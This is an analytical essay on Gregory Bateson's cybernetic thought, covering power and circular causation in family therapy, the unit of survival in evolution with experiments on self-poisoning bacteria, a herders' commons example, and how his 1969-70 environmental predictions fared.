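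Bateson thought a system could correct itself without protecting its members. Testifying to a Hawaii Senate committee in March 1970, he counted famine and war among nature's ways of correcting overpopulation and warned that nature might overcorrect.

### One-way power

Bateson thought "governor" was a bad name because it suggests that one part of the engine rules the others. The governor's arms respond to the engine's speed, which depends partly on what the arms did a moment ago. Every part of a circuit is similarly affected by its own earlier behavior, so he concluded that no part can have one-way control over the whole.

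Bateson's human example was Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. To control public opinion, Goebbels needed spies or polls to learn what Germans were thinking. He then had to adjust what he said and find out again how they responded. Bateson also revised the old saying that power corrupts, arguing that the *idea* of power does. It corrupts fastest those who believe in it, who are also the people who want power most, and he complained that democracies tend to give them power.

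The inference holds if "one-way" means that nothing comes back. But it doesn't show that influence is equal in both directions, and it doesn't support Bateson's further claim that control is a myth. A helmsman responds to every wave and still chooses the port. Goebbels learned from the reports he received which lies were working, and this didn't make him less powerful.

This problem was most serious in family therapy, where many therapists took their idea of circular causation from Bateson. If every member of a family is part of the circuit, a husband's violence can look like something the couple produce together. Michele Bograd objected in 1984 that such accounts can implicate a battered woman or excuse the man who beats her. According to McConaghy and Cottone in *La perspectiva sistémica de la violencia*, Paul Dell went further in 1989, arguing that a purely circular view leaves no way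 to distinguish abusers from victims, or to talk about power and violence at all.

Dell's solution was to say that Bateson was describing how systems are, while power belongs to how people experience them. McConaghy and Cottone similarly argue that nature is amoral but that violence is wrong from the human point of view, and they want therapists to uphold that judgement. Both replies allow for blame, but Dell concedes too much, because a broken arm is not just part of how somebody experiences a system. On Dell's reading, Bateson also held that exercising power eventually destroys the system, which would hardly be possible if power did not exist.

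A simpler answer is that explaining an event and assigning responsibility for it are different tasks. An explanation of a forest fire includes both the dry grass and the arsonist, but only the arsonist is responsible. A therapist can trace how a quarrel escalates and still blame the man who hit his wife, because he could have stopped.

Some therapists resisted this. *An Ecosystemic View of Family Violence* (1989) warns that simply blaming the "victimizer" is a trap too, because it separates two people whose behaviour is connected. In *Consensus/Dissensus*, Flemons (1989) sided with Bateson in his old dispute with Jay Haley, a former colleague, and proposed replacing talk of power altogether. But a woman in danger may need the separation that these writers distrust. Practitioners have since found ways to combine family therapy with protection. *Where is the Child in Family Therapy Service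 After Family Violence* describes a Norwegian public service that offers family therapy but also names acts as violence, arranges safety measures and works with child protection and the police.

### Computers as parts of circuits

Bateson told the 1969 conference that a computer does not think. The whole system of person, computer and environment thinks, because that system engages in trial and error. In his essay on alcoholism, he gave the same answer about whether the mind is in the brain. A computer and a brain are each only an arc of a larger circuit, apart from a few loops that are complete inside them.

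In a 1966 lecture at Sacramento State College, Bateson had warned that several governments were using computers and game theory to decide their foreign policy. Officials entered what seemed to be the rules of the international game, along with information about each nation's weapons and grievances, and asked for the move least likely to lose. They were tempted to follow the computer's advice, partly because doing so made them feel less responsible. But Bateson argued that a government that makes the recommended move also affirms the rules it entered. When its rivals do the same, the rules become more rigid for everyone, although they need to change.

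The 1969 remark is about where to draw the boundary of a thinking system, and the 1966 remark is about officials who trap themselves with their own assumptions. Neither is a warning about autonomous machines, but Bateson did say that cybernetics held other dangers that nobody had yet identified, and he mentioned the computerised files that governments keep on people.

In 2021, Griffiths applied Bateson's six criteria for mind, published in 1979, to artificial intelligence. He found that older programs, which manipulate symbols by fixed rules, consist of interacting parts, respond to differences and have their own energy supply. But they lack the right kind of circular causation, because their designers prevent them from changing how they work, and they lack the tangled hierarchy of messages found in living things. Neural networks come closer, because the results of their processing change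 how they process. Griffiths still thought they fell short, because people fix the architecture and the learning procedure from outside. He preferred to ask what sort of circuit forms when a person uses such a system.

That verdict applied to an earlier stage of the technology. AI agents in 2026 write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again, without a person taking part in each round. An agent and the computer it works on therefore meet the four criteria of 1969 about as well as the man with his axe and tree.

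## Organism plus environment as the unit of survival

Bateson also applied his reasoning about boundaries to evolution. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism depends on its environment.
2. Organisms that choose their moves with only their own survival in view end up destroying that environment.
3. They therefore destroy themselves.
4. So the unit of survival, the thing that persists or perishes as a whole, is the organism plus its environment.
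5. Darwin took the unit to be the individual, the family line, the species or something similar, so he named the wrong one.
6. The right unit is identical with the unit of mind.

Bateson told his New York audience that this identity was the most important generalization he had to offer. He thought population geneticists had already partly corrected Darwin by finding that the members of a wild population differ genetically, so some may be suited to new conditions. Bateson wanted to add the environment to the unit of survival, since it changes too.

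Organisms depend on an environment, but not necessarily the one they are in now. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983), the biologist Richard Lewontin gives the example of white pines in New England, which cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them. Hardwoods take their place, but the pines can survive as a species wherever their seeds reach open ground. An organism that destroys its surroundings destroys itself only if it has nowhere else to go, as would be the case if people destroyed the planet rather than a single lake.

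Bateson said that the past hundred years had demonstrated empirically the second premise, that an organism focused on its own survival ends up destroying its environment. But his evidence came from one species in an unusual century. Lewontin mentions grazing animals, which make the plants they eat grow faster by cropping and manuring them, and beavers, whose dams create the ponds they live in. These animals do not need to care about anything but themselves, so looking after oneself does not always ruin a habitat.

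The step to the fourth premise is even weaker. A fish dies if its pond dries up, but the pond can persist without the fish. This one-way dependence makes the pond a condition for the fish's survival, but it doesn't make the two a larger unit that lives or dies as a whole. Coral and the fish that graze around it come closer to what Bateson needed, because each helps the other survive. His practical advice holds despite this objection, since anyone who wants the fish to live still has to look after the pond.

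### What persists and what selection acts on

Biologists who argue about the "unit of selection" often mean different things by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates four questions: which entity interacts as a whole with its surroundings, so that some of its kind leave more descendants than others; which entity reproduces or passes on its structure in copies; which acquires adaptations; and which benefits in the long run. When faster deer escape wolves and slower ones do not, the deer are the entities interacting with their surroundings, and their genes are the entities passing on copies. Richard Dawkins would add that the genes are also the ultimate beneficiaries.

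Bateson was asking a fifth question, about what persists. The answer can be "the deer and its forest" even if selection acts on deer. For selection to act on pairs of organism and environment, there would have to be many such pairs that differed from one another, and the more successful ones would have to produce more pairs like themselves. Beaver families with their dams might just meet these conditions. Biologists also debate whether an animal and its resident microbes can form one unit of selection. But the planet doesn't compete with other planets or reproduce, so selection among planets cannot have made it good at persisting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar confusion in the 1960s, when biologists on both sides of a dispute about group selection failed to distinguish whether selection acts on groups from whether groups have adaptations of their own.

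Selection also lacks foresight. It favours whatever reproduces best under present conditions and cannot respond to a disaster still some generations away. Bateson admired a passage in which Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, compared it to the governor of a steam engine, which corrects irregularities almost before anyone can see them. But a governor, too, responds to the engine's current speed.

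In extreme cases, traits that help individuals can drive their species extinct, which biologists call "evolutionary suicide". Jablonski's *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) notes that researchers have suggested large bodies in mammals and self-fertilization in plants as milder cases, because selection may favour these traits even though they raise the risk of extinction.

Hin and de Roos (2019), in *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, use a mathematical model to show how natural selection can drive a predator population to collapse. The predator changes its diet as it grows. The young compete with a smaller species for food, and the adults eat that species, which leaves more food for the young. A body suited to one stage is less suited to the other, and selection keeps improving one stage at the other's expense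 until the population crosses a threshold and collapses. The smaller species then eats so much of the shared food that young predators cannot grow up, so the predators cannot return. Adults eating their own young can prevent the collapse.

At each step towards extinction, the favoured predators did better than their rivals. Selection among individuals can therefore explain how a species destroys itself. Bateson treated self-destruction as evidence against Darwin's unit, but Darwin's theory is about which variants spread and does not imply that the resulting population will last.

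### Bacteria that poison themselves

Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, observed something very like Bateson's third premise in the laboratory. They grew a soil bacterium (*Paenibacillus* sp.) in a medium containing 1% glucose. As the bacteria multiplied, they released acids that lowered the medium's pH from a neutral 7 to about 4, a roughly thousandfold rise in the concentration of hydrogen ions. The bacteria cannot live in such acid, so they went straight from growing to dying, and after 24 hours the team found no viable cells.

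To check that the acid was responsible, the team added more phosphate buffer, which resists changes in pH. A small increase slowed the dying, and ten times the original concentration prevented it. At an intermediate concentration, crowded cultures died within a day while sparse ones survived. When the team moved a hundredth of each of these cultures into fresh medium every day, the populations rose and fell, because crowding led to a crash and the few survivors then acidified the medium less.

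Moderate doses of the antibiotic kanamycin, alcohol or salt, which normally harm bacteria, kept the population alive because they slowed its growth and so limited the acid. Without these substances the bacteria died from their own acid, and high doses also killed them. Less sugar also helped. The effect was not unique to this species. The team screened 119 soil strains and tested about twenty that changed the pH most, and five of those died in the same way unless they had extra buffer.

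These bacteria destroyed their environment and themselves without holding any premises, let alone a false one about the self. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that burning sugar fast benefits the individual bacterium, because one that held back would lose out while its neighbours ate. If so, selection among individuals explains the deaths quite well. A flask is also closed, whereas bacteria in soil may have neighbours in patches the acid didn't reach.

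Bateson argued in a 1968 paper that living systems need controls that respond to signals harmless in themselves. We breathe harder because carbon dioxide builds up, well before we run short of oxygen, and a diver who learns to ignore that signal is in danger. The bacteria lacked such a control, but Ratzke and colleagues mention species of *Burkholderia* that have one. These species detect how crowded they are through chemical signals and change their metabolism in time, while mutants that cannot do so poison themselves.

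### Organisms that make their surroundings

In a related experiment, Ratzke and Gore (2018), in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, studied one species that makes its medium too acid for itself and another that makes it too alkaline for itself. Their model predicted that the two could keep each other alive by undoing each other's changes to the pH. In a suitably buffered medium, the acid-maker stabilized the other species. That second species' survival therefore depends on its neighbour and the liquid they share as well as its own traits, which is the kind of dependence Bateson had in mind.

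Lewontin turned this dependence into a general view of evolution, which is the closest support for Bateson's position among biologists. He objected to the idea that organisms evolve to solve problems that already exist in their environment. Thrushes use stones to break snail shells, so stones are part of a thrush's environment but not a woodpecker's, even if they lie at the foot of the woodpecker's tree. Living things also made the oxygen-rich air that land animals now have to cope with.

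Lewontin expressed the contrast in equations. Let *O* be the state of the organisms and *E* the state of the environment. In the view he rejected, organisms respond to an environment that changes by its own laws:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*)

In his own view, each affects how the other changes:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*)

The only difference is the *O* in the last bracket, which closes the circuit between organism and environment. He described the ancestors of sea lions as land carnivores for which water was at first a marginal habitat. Each small adaptation to water made water more important to their lives, which favoured further adaptations to it.

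This supports Bateson's claim that nobody can understand organisms apart from their surroundings, but it keeps the two as separate variables, *O* and *E*. The equations apply equally well to the dying *Paenibacillus* and a thriving reef. Bateson considered Darwin's separation of organism from environment a very great error, while Lewontin considered it a necessary stage. Lewontin thought that Darwin had to separate the two to break with Lamarck's theory, in which organisms change through their own striving, and that biologists should now put them back together.

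### Is the unit of survival also the unit of mind?

Bateson let the boundary of a mind vary with the behaviour to be explained, but he presented the unit of survival as a fact that biologists had got wrong. If only the boundary of the mind depends on what is being explained, the mind and the unit of survival cannot be identical.

The example of the man felling a tree with an axe shows the difficulty. While he works, the unit of mind is the man, the axe and the tree. The circuit works well until the tree falls, but it would be odd to say that this unit had survived.

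Bateson's best reply is that units of survival vary too. He replaced the series of individual, family line and species with a hierarchy of gene-in-organism, organism-in-environment and ecosystem. On this reading, the right unit depends on whose survival is in question, and the same rule applies to both minds and survival, namely that the unit's boundary should not cut a pathway the explanation needs. The parallel is real and probably useful, but it undermines his complaint against Darwin, because the individual deer may then be the right unit for the question Darwin was asking.

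The meaning of "survival" also changes during the argument. The first three premises are about organisms, but Bateson also said that Socrates is dead as a body while much of him lives on in the ideas people still discuss. That is a reasonable claim about ideas, but their survival does little for an organism that has ruined its environment.

### Ten herders

Bateson blamed the damage on false premises, but it can also occur when people reason correctly from true ones. Suppose ten herders share a pasture and each can add one animal. Each added animal gains its owner 1 but reduces the pasture's value by 3. The herders share that loss equally, so each loses 0.3 for every animal added. Adding an animal therefore leaves a herder 0.7 better off, whatever the others do. If all ten add one, each ends up with 1 − (10 × 0.3), or −2.

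Even if every herder understands the whole circuit from grass to animals and back, and agrees with Bateson about the mind, each will still do better by adding another animal. They need an agreement they can enforce, and a fine of 0.8 per animal would be enough.

Bateson might answer that the premise "What interests me is me" is mistaken. A herder who counted everyone's losses as his own would see a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, and would not add the animal. That would solve the problem, but caring mainly about oneself is a preference, and it is hard to see how a preference can be false. Selfishness also isn't always destructive, since a selfish herder who owned the whole pasture would bear the full loss of 3 and would not add the animal either.

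### What conscious purpose leaves out

Bateson's answer to the far-sighted egoist was that people rarely see the whole circuit they are acting on. In two papers from 1968, he argued that consciousness receives only a small part of what goes on in the mind. It could not receive everything, just as a television set could not report on all its own workings, because it would need extra circuitry to do so and still more to report on that circuitry. Something must therefore select what reaches consciousness, and Bateson thought this was largely purpose. A person who wants D notices that B leads to C and C leads to D, and then does B without seeing the rest of any circuit to which they belong.

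Bateson retold the story of Eden to illustrate that an organism survives only together with its environment. Adam piles one box on another to reach an apple and is delighted that planning works. As he and Eve keep planning, the topsoil disappears and some of the plants become weeds. Adam concludes that God is vengeful. People had always thought this way, but Bateson believed that modern machinery and pesticides had made the habit deadly.

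Bateson's best real example was the insecticide DDT, which he described to a Hawaii Senate committee in 1970. People adopted it to protect crops and to save soldiers from malaria, and it did both. Meanwhile, insects became resistant, the animals that ate them died, manufacturers invested heavily in the product, and the population it helped to feed kept growing. By the time the danger was clear, the world depended on DDT. Each step served its purpose, so this could happen without anyone being wicked or stupid.

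This explains DDT better than it explains the herders, who see the whole circuit and are trapped anyway. Bateson came closer to their problem when he wrote about companies. In the boardroom, his Mr Smith is expected to think only of the company's purposes, although as a whole person he may know better. The fault is more in the arrangement than in Mr Smith's beliefs. Bateson also conceded that very little was known about how consciousness selects what it receives. Conscious inquiry can follow a whole circuit, as the scientists who traced DDT through birds and fish had done. He wanted people to keep such thinking and join it with art, love, religion and contact with nature.

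Bateson also thought the worst premises were Western, and told the therapists that much Oriental philosophy was saner. Varella, Novaes and colleagues (2025), in *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action*, review evidence that makes this doubtful. Piro hunters in the Peruvian Amazon pursue animals that are vulnerable to local extinction, choosing what brings in the most meat now. Human expansion in the late Pleistocene, long before Western societies existed, coincided with extinctions of large mammals. But Pacific islanders developed ways to conserve marine life well before Western societies did, and at least 36% of the world's remaining preserved forests are in Indigenous territories.

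So people can overuse nature without Western ideas, though such ideas may still make the overuse worse. How much worse is hard to tell, because societies with different ideas usually also differ in population and technology. In the 1970 testimony, Bateson named technology, population growth and mistaken attitudes as three causes that reinforce one another. He thought that all three were necessary for disaster, so correcting any one would be enough to prevent it. This is a more modest claim than the one he made to the therapists, that the threats arise from errors in our habits of thought.

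### What happened next

In 1969, Bateson gave his audience "an even chance" of getting through twenty years without a disaster worse than the destruction of a nation or group of nations. They got through, but this counts only slightly against his estimate. Someone who had put the risk at 5% would have given that outcome a probability of 0.95, compared with Bateson's 0.5, so the result favours the lower estimate by less than two to one. His warning in New York that the old premises might destroy us within twenty or thirty years was conditional, and he admitted that nobody knew the date.

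The possible world famine "in the immediate future" did not happen either. The population has more than doubled since 1969, from about 3.6 billion to over 8 billion, but grain harvests have grown slightly faster, largely because of new crop varieties and fertilizer. The United Nations estimated that 673 million people still went hungry in 2024.

Bateson's firmest prediction was wrong. He told the senators it was "reasonably certain" that DDT had doomed all the fish-eating birds. The United States banned nearly all uses of DDT in 1972, and bald eagles, which eat a lot of fish, increased from about 400 known nesting pairs in the lower 48 states in 1963 to an estimated 71,000 in 2019. Warnings like his may have helped bring about the ban and so helped prevent the outcome he predicted.

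He had also cited Kaneohe Bay in Hawaii and Lake Erie, "a slimy green mess", as examples of what Western premises lead to. Honolulu moved its sewage outfalls out of the bay in 1977 and 1978. The water cleared, and by 1983 coral covered roughly twice as much of the reefs as in the early 1970s. But the sewage now went into the open ocean, and unusually warm water bleached the bay's corals in 2014 and 2015.

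Lake Erie, one of Bateson's examples, is a good test of his claim to the senators that piecemeal measures leave the deeper causes in place. In 1972 the United States and Canada agreed to reduce the phosphorus that fed the lake's algae. Better sewage treatment and limits on phosphates in detergents cut the amount entering the lake by more than half, and the lake recovered, but the algae later returned. In 2014 their toxins left about 400,000 people around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for more than two days. On the U.S. government's severity scale, the record bloom of 2015 scored 10.5 and the bloom of 2024 scored 6.6. Most of the phosphorus now comes from farms, as rain washes fertilizer and manure into the rivers. Fertilizer had also helped to prevent the famine Bateson feared.

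That closely matches the pattern he described with DDT. The rise in carbon dioxide from about 325 parts per million in 1969 to about 425 in 2024 fits it too, and Bateson had already listed the melting of the Antarctic ice among the dangers. But the piecemeal measures improved Lake Erie for some decades and saved the eagles, and the people responsible for them did not have to believe that the lake was part of their minds. In New York, Bateson had advised against trusting any policy from people who had not yet made the new way of thinking a habit. He said he had not made it a habit himself, and two months later he was advising the Hawaii Senate.
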